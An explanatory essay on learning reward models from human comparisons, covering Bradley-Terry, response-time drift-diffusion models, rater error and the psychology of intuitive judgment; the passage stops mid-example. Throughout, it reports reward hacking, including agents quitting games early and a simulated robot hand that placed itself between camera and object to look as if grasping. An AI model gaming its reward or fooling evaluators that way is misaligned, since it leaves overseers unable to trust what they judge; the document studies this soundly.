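# When people can judge an AI's behaviour quickly and intuitively, and what that means for learned reward models

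## Learning a reward from human judgments, and the claim that quick judgments make it work

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated room, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards later. The part of the program that chooses the actions is its policy, and the ordered record of what it saw and did is a trajectory. The reward is the policy's only source of information about its goal, so whoever writes the reward sets the goal, and any mistakes in the reward become part of it.

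A reward is usually easy to specify for games, since Atari games keep score and the rules of chess settle who won. Most of what people want from a machine has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write that formula. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Interactive Agents Team, DeepMind, 2022) uses the everyday example of asking someone to set a cup down near you. Code that rewarded success would have to handle every way of phrasing the request and every way of carrying it out, ignore the colour of the cup, and define what counts as near.

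Designers can always write a rough version of the reward, and the policy will then satisfy that version. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want is usually called reward hacking.

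People can also teach an AI by demonstration, but only if they can perform the behaviour themselves. Nobody can show a many-jointed robot with a non-human body how to walk, and a program that learns from demonstrators struggles to outdo them. Judging is less demanding because a person may recognise behaviour they cannot perform, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on such judgments.

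### The loop

A person could in principle sit beside the machine and hand out every reward. The hours rule it out, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict what a person would think of a piece of behaviour, and let that network hand out the rewards. This second network is the reward model. Three processes run side by side:

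1. The policy acts and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Software picks pairs of short clips from those trajectories and shows them to a person, the rater, who says which clip is better. This judgment is a comparison.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far, and its new predictions feed back into the training of the policy.

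The clips lasted one to two seconds. The raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they averaged three to five seconds per pair. They could also rate two clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs that raters couldn't compare. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for training the reward model.

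### From "this one is better" to a number

A comparison is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how choices relate to hidden values. Write $R(A)$ for the predicted rewards in clip A, added up over the clip. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

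In the same way, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference counts, adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this as the standard form for the reward models of language models. To build one, engineers typically take a trained language model and replace the part that outputs words with a layer that outputs a single number.

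Training consists of choosing the rewards that make the raters' actual answers least surprising. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all the pairs, $\mu_A$ is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B, $\mu_B$ is the reverse, and a tie makes both one half.

Suppose the reward model currently gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. A rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and pushes the totals apart, while a rater who picks B adds 1.31 and pushes them together more strongly. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The reward model thus learns the size of the gap from the share of raters who prefer each clip, whether or not those raters are right.

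The formula needs a correction for careless answers. If the gap is 10, the bare formula gives a rater about one chance in 22,000 of picking B, and a single accidental choice of B adds 10 to the loss. People make such slips at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the answer, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. The chance of picking B then never falls below 5%, and the same slip adds only 3. This correction handles mistakes that fall in either direction, but not a mistake that most raters share.

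### The 2022 claim

The Interactive Agents Team was training an agent to follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated house. In the introduction to its paper, the team claims that, in general, when people can "naturally, intuitively, and quickly provide such judgments", reinforcement learning on the resulting reward models "can effectively improve agents". It cites four earlier projects in support, including the one by Christiano and colleagues. The team does not define the three adverbs or say how quick a judgment must be, so what follows is an interpretation.

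"Naturally" means that people should be able to answer the question as they would in ordinary life, without first learning a special scale. Numerical scores seem to fail this test. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe that people are generally poor at training agents by giving them numbers directly, partly because the numbers they give depend on how the agent is currently behaving. "Intuitively" means that the rater sees which clip is better without having to work it out. The Interactive Agents Team returns to this word later in the paper, writing that comparison works well when people can easily tell which option is worth more. That tends to happen when they can compare the two intuitively, as they can with two apples but not with an apple and an orange. "Quickly" refers to how long each judgment takes, and therefore how much it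 costs. Seven hundred comparisons take just under an hour at five seconds each, but almost 117 hours at ten minutes each.

A task can meet some of the three requirements without meeting the others. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Anyone can check the letters in seconds, but they do it by applying a rule rather than by intuition. Judging a novel can be intuitive but slow. A reader may know whether it was any good as soon as they finish it, but reading it takes days.

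The team claims that quick, intuitive judgment is sufficient for success, not that it is necessary. A project that trained a good policy on slow, careful judgments would therefore not contradict the claim. Quick, intuitive judgments that produced a bad policy would count against it, but one such failure would not refute it, because the team wrote "can" and the cause may be bad engineering. Refuting the claim would take a pattern of failures. The four cited projects all succeeded, so even if judging was quick in every one, they would not show that slow judging leads to failure.

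"Improve" is also a weak claim, because an agent can improve and still be far from doing what people want.

### Neighbouring claims

Five years earlier, OpenAI had announced its joint work with DeepMind on the method in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which warns that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what correct behaviour looks like. Good results therefore require good intuition, however quickly people judge. An intuition can be immediate but wrong, so the two statements are consistent only if "intuitively" in the 2022 sentence means that people's intuitions are right. In OpenAI's own example, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look to the people judging the video as if it were grasping the object.

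Leike and colleagues (2018) rest their whole research programme on a different assumption: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Lambert gives much the same idea as a core reason why preference data works so well for language models. By "easier", Leike and colleagues mean that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights, not that it takes seconds. Their assumption can therefore hold where the 2022 condition of quick judgment fails. For example, peer reviewers can assess a research paper with far less work than it took to write, but reviewing is still slow. The reverse can also happen. Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can amount to answering the question again. Deciding whether a photograph shows a cat takes a second, and so does checking the answer.

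Leike and colleagues support their assumption by pointing to computational complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is fast. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the class of problems in question (NP) is defined as those whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. A customer could reject any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a plainer one, but this works only if the supplier isn't searching for programs that look plain and aren't. Training a policy is a search for whatever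 behaviour earns reward, and the robot hand shows that this can be behaviour that only looks right.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an unaided person may not be able to evaluate some outcomes at all, such as those involving machine code, corporate networks, folded proteins or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem.

A later essay on Jason Wei's website, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, goes much further than the 2022 sentence. Its "law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, so tasks that are hard to check should be hard to train on. That comes close to supplying the missing "only". The essay also usefully separates verifiability into parts, including that everyone agrees what a good solution is, that checking takes a few seconds, and that the result of the check correlates tightly with quality. Oddly, it labels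 the first of these "objective truth", although agreement is not the same as truth.

### Four meanings of "easy to judge"

When people call a task easy to judge, they may mean any of four things, and they often present evidence for one as if it supported another.

The plainest is time per judgment. A clock measures it, and it includes the watching or reading as well as the deciding.

Agreement is how often two raters give the same judgment. Researchers like to report it because they can compute it from the judgments alone, but for the same reason it cannot show that the judgments are right. Two people watching the robot hand from the same camera angle could agree that it had grasped the object when it had not.

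Accuracy is how often a judgment matches an independent standard of what is correct or wanted. It is the hardest of the four to measure, since people were asked to judge because no written standard existed. Christiano and colleagues could measure it only because they had hidden the Atari score from the agent and could look at it afterwards. Raters are also comparing answers, and as Lambert points out, the one they pick is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is better than the alternative on the screen, but both may be wrong.

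Human judgments may stop tracking quality once a policy trains against them. Suppose raters judge 98 clips in 100 correctly, and the two they get wrong show the same trick. A policy that happens to find the trick earns reward for it and repeats it, and before long most of the clips the raters see are of the sort they get wrong. Their accuracy falls, though they are no worse at judging, because training has changed the clips they see.

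This can fail because the reward model extrapolates to behaviour no one has judged, or because the raters misjudge what they see, and the remedies differ. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward climbed while the true game score collapsed, and raters could not catch the error because no one was judging the new agent's behaviour. The Interactive Agents Team notes more generally that a reward model is only useful near the current policy, so people have to keep supplying judgments as training goes on. Fresh judgments would not have helped with the robot hand, where the raters were fooled. OpenAI dealt with that by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could estimate depth.

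Time is the only one of the four conditions that the team states explicitly in its three adverbs. Quick judgment is enough only if the other three also hold. Speed directly helps with one part of this, because when a judgment takes seconds, people can keep judging as the policy changes, and the reward model is less likely to become outdated.

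## Theory: what speed and error do to a learned reward

A rater may answer in two seconds because the question is easy, or because they want to finish early. Telling these cases apart requires a model that predicts both the choice and the response time. The standard one in psychology is the drift-diffusion model. It contains the Bradley-Terry model as a special case, so its implications about speed apply directly to reward models.

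### How evidence turns into an answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version. The rater first spends some time taking in the two options, for example by reading them. After that, evidence builds up as a single number that starts at zero, rises when the rater's impressions favour option A and falls when they favour B. At time $\tau$ it is

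$$E(\tau) = u\tau + B(\tau)$$

where $u$ is how much more the rater values A than B, and $B(\tau)$ is random noise whose variance grows by 1 each second. The rater picks A when the evidence reaches a barrier at $a$, and picks B when it reaches $-a$. The barrier stands for caution, since a higher one means that the rater wants more evidence before answering.

Suppose A is the better option in the rater's eyes, so that $u$ is positive. Then

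$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

and when the two options are equally good, the mean decision time is $a^2$. "Correct" here means only that raters pick what they themselves value more.

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of $2au$. A reward model trained on choices therefore learns the difference in value multiplied by the rater's caution, and cannot separate the two.

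### Easy questions and hurried raters

Putting numbers into the formulas gives the following.

| Situation | Barrier $a$ | Difference $u$ | Correct | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, careful rater | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Hard question, careful rater | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Easy question, hurried rater | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Hard question, extremely careful rater | 10 | 0.2 | 98% | 48 |

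A careful rater answers the easy question in half the time the hard one takes, and far more reliably. A rater who hurries through the easy question is faster still, but makes more than six times as many mistakes. So an answer can be fast because the question is easy or because the rater is in a hurry, but only the first makes it more reliable.

Raters can answer hard questions more accurately by taking longer, but the time needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the difference in value. The difference in the hard question is ten times smaller than in the easy one, so getting it right 98% of the time takes a hundred times as long. Telling raters to slow down is therefore reasonable for moderately hard questions but impractical for very hard ones.

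Caution also varies a lot between people. Li and colleagues fitted the model to 42 people who chose between pairs of food gambles, and found barriers from 0.7 to 2.5. Choosing between two equally good options, the least cautious person would take about half a second on average and the most cautious about six seconds. A three-second response is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how cautious the person is.

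*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in this model, the choice and the response time are independent for one rater and one question. If the same person answers the same question many times, their quick answers are right just as often as their slow ones. Speed gives information about how easy the question was and how cautious the rater was, but once both are known, it adds nothing about whether the answer is right.

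Real people depart from this model. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that in some experiments with difficult tasks, errors are often faster than correct answers. Psychologists model this by letting the evidence start from a random point instead of zero, so that a rater sometimes begins close to the wrong barrier. Errors can also be slower than correct answers if raters lose patience and lower their barrier as time passes, which makes their later answers less accurate.

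### Information per hour of judging

Quick judgments have an obvious advantage, which is that people can make more of them. To weigh this against their errors, one can count bits. If either option is equally likely to be the better one, a perfectly reliable comparison supplies one bit. A comparison with error rate $e$ supplies at most

$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

and dividing by the time per judgment gives a rate. This is an upper bound, because questions overlap and no reward model extracts everything from the answers. It also assumes that errors are independent of one another.

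- A rater who takes 4 seconds and errs 10% of the time supplies up to 478 bits an hour.
- A rater who takes 4 seconds and errs 40% of the time supplies up to 26.
- A rater who takes an hour and errs 5% of the time supplies up to 0.7.

The drop from 478 to 26 shows how much designers can gain by choosing questions that people can answer. Hurrying raters through the easy question in the table also helps if we count only decision time, since the hurried rater supplies about 2.5 bits a second and the careful one 1.8. But raters also have to take in the question, which took people in the food experiment about three quarters of a second on average. With that time included, the careful rater supplies 0.71 bits a second and the hurried one 0.51. The longer the options take to read or watch, the less sense it makes to hurry the decision.

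Taken at face value, the measure strongly favours fast ratings. A rater who spends four seconds on each judgement would need to be right only 51.7% of the time to match one who spends an hour and is right 95% of the time. The measure would be a poor guide to training a medical AI because it assumes that errors are independent.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose 11 raters answer the same question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 75% of the time, and with 101 raters about 98% of the time. This error is random, so spending more time and money on collecting ratings can remove it.

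If the question contains a trick, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 raters is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%. Because this error is systematic, collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The bit count doesn't reveal this problem, because $H(0.9)$ equals $H(0.1)$. A four-second rater who is wrong 90% of the time provides 478 bits an hour, the same as one who is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who knew about the mistake could use those bits by reversing every answer. But the people training a reward model don't know about it, since they rely on the raters to learn which behaviour is better.

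In the drift-diffusion model, answers can also be fast, consistent and wrong. The raters fooled by OpenAI's simulated robot hand presumably felt no doubt as their evidence drifted steadily towards the wrong barrier. More caution, meaning a higher barrier, would not have helped. If the drift is $-2$, raising the barrier from 0.5 to 1 increases the share of wrong answers from 88% to 98%.

Agreement between raters can also be misleading. Imagine two sets of judgments that are both 90% accurate. In the first, each rater errs at random on a tenth of the questions, so two raters agree 82% of the time. In the second, all raters get the same tenth wrong, so they always agree. The second set is more dangerous despite its higher agreement. Random errors shrink the learned reward gaps between options but leave the better option ahead everywhere, whereas the shared error puts the worse option ahead on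 a whole class of behaviour, which a policy can then find and exploit.

Experiments support the claim that random error is fairly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded judgments and corrupted a growing share of the labels at random. On RewardBench, a test of reward models where guessing scores about 0.5, they scored 0.80 with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 0.76 with half and 0.72 with three quarters. The score fell to 0.53 only when every label was random. Scores fell least on safety questions, and more on reasoning and difficult chat.

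The same experiments also included a systematic shift in the ratings, which did little harm. The shift was uniform, so it favoured no particular kind of answer, and the result doesn't show that other systematic errors are harmless. Systematic error does damage when it correlates with something the reward model can detect, such as length or a flattering tone.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if raters share working conditions, their state when they judge can push them in the same direction on the same kinds of prompt. In one illustration, a preference moves from 50% to 53%. Under Bradley-Terry, this creates a reward gap of 0.12 between two answers that should score equally, and more comparisons from the same raters would only measure that gap more precisely. Even a gap this small matters, because a policy that can write either answer equally easily gets the most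 reward by writing the favoured one every time.

Reward models can also favour superficial features of this kind more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied such features in language models' answers. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and −0.12 with those of people, and the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traces the problem to imbalances in the training data. A reward model can therefore learn to reward a feature from data produced by people who mildly dislike it.

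### How much harm a small bias can do

People never behave exactly as a statistical model assumes, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a disastrous one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where an algorithm infers the reward that best explains what people do.

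Their first result is that an almost correct model of people can still lead the algorithm to a badly wrong reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model of people and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

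A simplified version of their example shows how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether low or high numbers give the most reward. When the parameter is almost exactly 0, low numbers give the most reward, but the person has a quirk that draws them strongly to a tiny interval around 0.7. If they pick 0.7, the algorithm infers that high numbers give high reward, while anyone who knew of the quirk would infer the opposite. Yet the interval can be so narrow that the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour.

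Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the data the algorithm happens to use. That is plausible for demonstrations but less reassuring for a policy in training, which tends to fill the data with cases that raters misjudge.

Their second result is more encouraging. It rests on an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this assumption,

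$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model of people}$$

where the error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $c$ measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward. A better model of people then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, but it held up well in tests. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control, and also recorded ten real people landing a simulated spacecraft, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to what these people did, the error in the reward shrank, and small errors in the model never caused a sudden collapse.

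The guarantee covers the reward's parameters but not the behaviour of a policy trained with that reward. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments magnify even small differences between the learned reward and the true one.

The theorem is about demonstrations, but a similar calculation is possible for a single comparison. Under Bradley-Terry, $p(1-p)$ takes the place of $c$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the better option. Its value is 0.24 when $p$ is 60% and 0.02 when $p$ is 98%, so the limit on the error is loosest when raters are nearly unanimous. A bias that raises $p$ from 60% to 62% increases the learned reward gap by 0.08, while one that raises $p$ from 97% to 99% increases it by 1.12, about thirteen times as much.

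### Why very easy questions teach little about size

Easy questions are therefore an efficient way to learn which option is better, but they reveal little about how much better it is. Suppose 20 equally careful raters, each with a barrier of 1, compare two options. If the difference in value is 2, all 20 will agree about 70% of the time. If it is 3, this rises to about 95%. A unanimous vote is consistent with both differences, and occasional slips of the finger would obscure the little dissent that occurs.

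The strength of a preference matters because a policy has to make trade-offs, such as accepting a small loss now for a large gain later. Knowing the strength also helps a reward model generalise. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B. It follows that they prefer B to C, even though nobody asked them to compare the two.

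Votes split on hard questions, so those questions reveal more about how strongly people prefer one response to another. But they take longer to answer, and the answers are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Leaving ties aside, that is the rate to expect if they picked the response they really preferred 80% of the time. Judgments of "slightly better" were so much less consistent than judgments of "much better" that the researchers left the "slightly better" ones out of their tests.

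Response times offer a way around this. In the example with 20 raters, the mean decision time is 0.48 seconds when the difference is 2 and 0.33 seconds when it is 3, even if every vote is the same. Li and colleagues use the relation

$$\frac{u}{a} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

which follows from the two formulas above, with a choice of A counting as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$. Their analysis also shows how much the times add. With a barrier of 1 and a difference of 0.2, they add almost nothing. With a difference of 2, an answer with its time is worth about seven answers without, and with a difference of 4, more than 180.

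Response times can help distinguish easy questions from hurried raters. We can estimate $2au$ from choices alone, and $u/a$ from choices and times together. These values are 4 and 2 for the careful rater on the easy question, and 2 and 4 for the hurried rater. Halving their product and taking the square root gives $u$, the true difference in value, which is 2 for both raters. This requires many answers from people with similar caution, but large datasets often contain only one answer per question.

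Response times can also help combine the votes of raters who disagree. Suppose three quarters of raters slightly prefer A, with a difference of 0.5, and the remaining quarter strongly prefer B, with a difference of 3. With a barrier of 1, A wins 55% of the votes, although the average preference is for B. The votes for B tend to be much faster, which indicates how strongly those raters feel. Echenique and colleagues (2026) prove that response times can be used to recover the average preference even when raters are anonymous and each answers only once, provided they all have the same barrier. Response times don't correct a mistake that raters share. A rater who is quickly and confidently fooled looks the same as one with a strong and well-founded preference, so a method that trusts fast answers more would give the mistake extra weight.

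### Tests with simulated and real response times

Most of the favourable results come from simulated response times. Li and colleagues took three datasets of real choices, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person, and used the fitted models to simulate their answers. The task was to identify each person's favourite option within a fixed amount of time. Using response times along with choices consistently led to fewer mistakes than using choices alone. It also beat a strategy of seeking out hard questions, which use up the available time. But because the simulated people followed the model by construction, the experiment could not test how well the method works when real people depart from it.

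The same limitation applies to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), by Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis. They prove that, for simple reward models, the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Their method estimates how long each question should take, then trains the reward model so that it is insensitive to small errors in that estimate. It did better than training on choices alone in every experiment, including one with a large collection of AI-generated images. The images came from a real dataset, but an existing scoring model supplied the preferences, and a drift-diffusion simulation supplied the choices and times.

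Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues make weaker assumptions. Their method, ResponseRank, compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one rater, so that a slow reader isn't mistaken for someone with weak preferences. Within each group, it trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps to the faster answers. On synthetic tasks with simulated times, ResponseRank matched the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data.

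Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of language model responses with judgments and recorded times from 227 crowdworkers. The times did not help. They suspect this was because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which lengthened the recorded times. When they instead used agreement among the four people who judged each pair as the measure of preference strength, the score on a newer version of RewardBench rose by 3 percentage points, and the method matched the standard one with about 30% fewer pairs.

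Real response times have proved useful for simpler choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used the recorded times of the 42 people in the food experiment. Given 16 choices by people who were not in its training data, their model predicted further choices with 70.5% accuracy with the times and 63.1% without them. Echenique and colleagues (2026) used almost 14,000 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and ten dollars later. Their estimate of the average preference from choices alone was already close to the target, with a similarity of about 0.994 out of 1, and adding response times raised this to 0.998.

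People can recognise a snack or a sum of money in a moment, so most of the recorded time is probably spent deciding. When they compare two long answers from a language model, they spend much of the time reading, and how long that takes depends on the length of the text and their reading speed. Li and colleagues add that crowdworkers' attention wanders, which makes their times even less reliable. Echenique and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should record times anyway, since it costs almost nothing and the standard datasets for language models do not yet include them.

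## Experiments on how people judge: when quick answers are reliable

In the drift-diffusion model, a strong impression produces a quick answer, but the model doesn't explain where a rater's impressions come from. Whether the answer is right depends on the source of the impression. Psychologists had spent decades studying this dependence before anyone trained a reward model.

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

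Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying fire commanders and other professionals who made remarkably good snap judgments, while Daniel Kahneman had long shown that snap judgments are often bad, even when experts make them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

They use the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition, that intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by interviewing them about particular cases. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature,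 and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

If intuition is recognition, it can be reliable only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that actually go with what the person is judging. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but has no valid cues to learn, because if public information could predict that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it.

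Kahneman and Klein compare professions using a 1992 review by James Shanteau. Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, chess masters, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Whether a rater is an expert therefore depends on the task.

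People can't tell which of their intuitions to trust by how confident they feel. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. About half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get this wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. The error is systematic, so collecting more votes would not correct it.

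These conditions suggest which judgments a reward model can safely learn from. Adults have watched bodies move all their lives, so they are well practised at seeing whether something is walking or falling over. But someone who compares medical answers for a living rarely finds out whether the answer they chose was correct, so a thousand comparisons will probably make them faster but no more accurate. Any skill they have must come from elsewhere, such as years of treating patients. The conditions matter less for questions purely of taste, because people don't need feedback to know which of two snacks they want.

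Training a policy can also undermine the first condition. A policy rewarded for a cue may learn to produce the cue without the thing it indicates, as OpenAI's simulated robot hand did.

Kahneman and Klein describe an even worse case, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment, where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century doctor often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, his predictions came true. Raters' choices likewise shape what they see next, and seeing a trick more often doesn't show them that it is a trick.

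### Why comparing is easier than scoring

People are poor at placing a single item on a scale. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reported that listeners could sort tones into only about six pitches before they began to confuse them. But people easily hear much smaller differences when one tone follows another.

Scoring is even harder when the scale is unfamiliar. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues asked 294 students to rate from 0 to 10 a fictional foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university. Each student saw one applicant with one test score. All of them knew that higher scores were better, but they had different information about the test. The table gives the average ratings.

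| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who were told nothing more rated all four scores about the same, with no statistically significant differences. Those who knew the average rated the high scores above the low ones but made little further distinction. Only those who knew the full range told all four apart. Yet any of these students could have said immediately which of two applicants had the better score if they had seen them side by side.

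Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people see the options together and separate evaluation when they see each one alone. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) proposed that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so they count for more in joint evaluation. In one of his experiments, students set salaries for two computer programmers. The first had written 70 programs in an obscure language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the second had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered the first $33,200 and the second $31,200. Among students who saw only one, the first was offered $26,800 and the second $32,700. Students could judge a grade average on its own, but they needed the comparison to see that 70 programs was a lot.

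Another experiment tested this explanation by telling some students the range of distortion on the market. Students said what they would pay for two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Students who saw both would pay $228 for the low-distortion player and $204 for the other. Students who saw only one would pay $212 for the low-distortion player or $256 for the other. The order reversed because hardly anyone knows whether the first player's distortion figure, 0.003%, is good. When the experimenter told other students that players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, they would pay more for the low-distortion player whether they saw both ($222 and $186) or only one ($222 and $177).

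Comparing therefore had an advantage because raters otherwise lacked a reference, which a well-designed rating scale can provide. Designers who want scores would do well to show raters very good and very bad examples first.

When people judge options separately, without a reference, they can even rate a plainly worse option higher. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes above a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. A rater who scores answers one at a time might likewise score a long answer with one obvious slip below a shorter answer that contains less.

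Joint evaluation does not necessarily give the right answer. In another of these experiments, students who saw two music dictionaries together would pay more for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for one with 10,000 entries that looked new. When the dictionaries were shown separately, students valued the smaller one more. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) questions whether the larger dictionary is better, since it is less portable and slower to search. It adds that sellers could exploit side-by-side comparison by advertising a screen with 1.073 billion colours against a competitor's 16.7 million, while drawing attention away from their own product's shorter battery life. Reward learning is open to the same problem, because a policy can earn reward for any difference that stands out in a side-by-side comparison, whether or not it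 matters.

Sometimes people's answers depend on how the question is asked, and neither answer is a mistake. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which people considered ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they saw them one at a time, 71% rated the second higher. A reward model trained on the comparisons would learn to put money before equality, and one trained on the ratings would learn the opposite. The designers would be choosing between these values when they chose the form of the question, probably without noticing.

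### Choosing questions that people can answer

Showing people two options side by side doesn't help them judge if the options are nearly the same. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) showed that a popular method for choosing questions tended to produce such pairs.

Their example is a household robot that picks up plates and needs to learn how fast its user would like it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because a correct answer would rule out half the range, like a good question in a game of twenty questions. But nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

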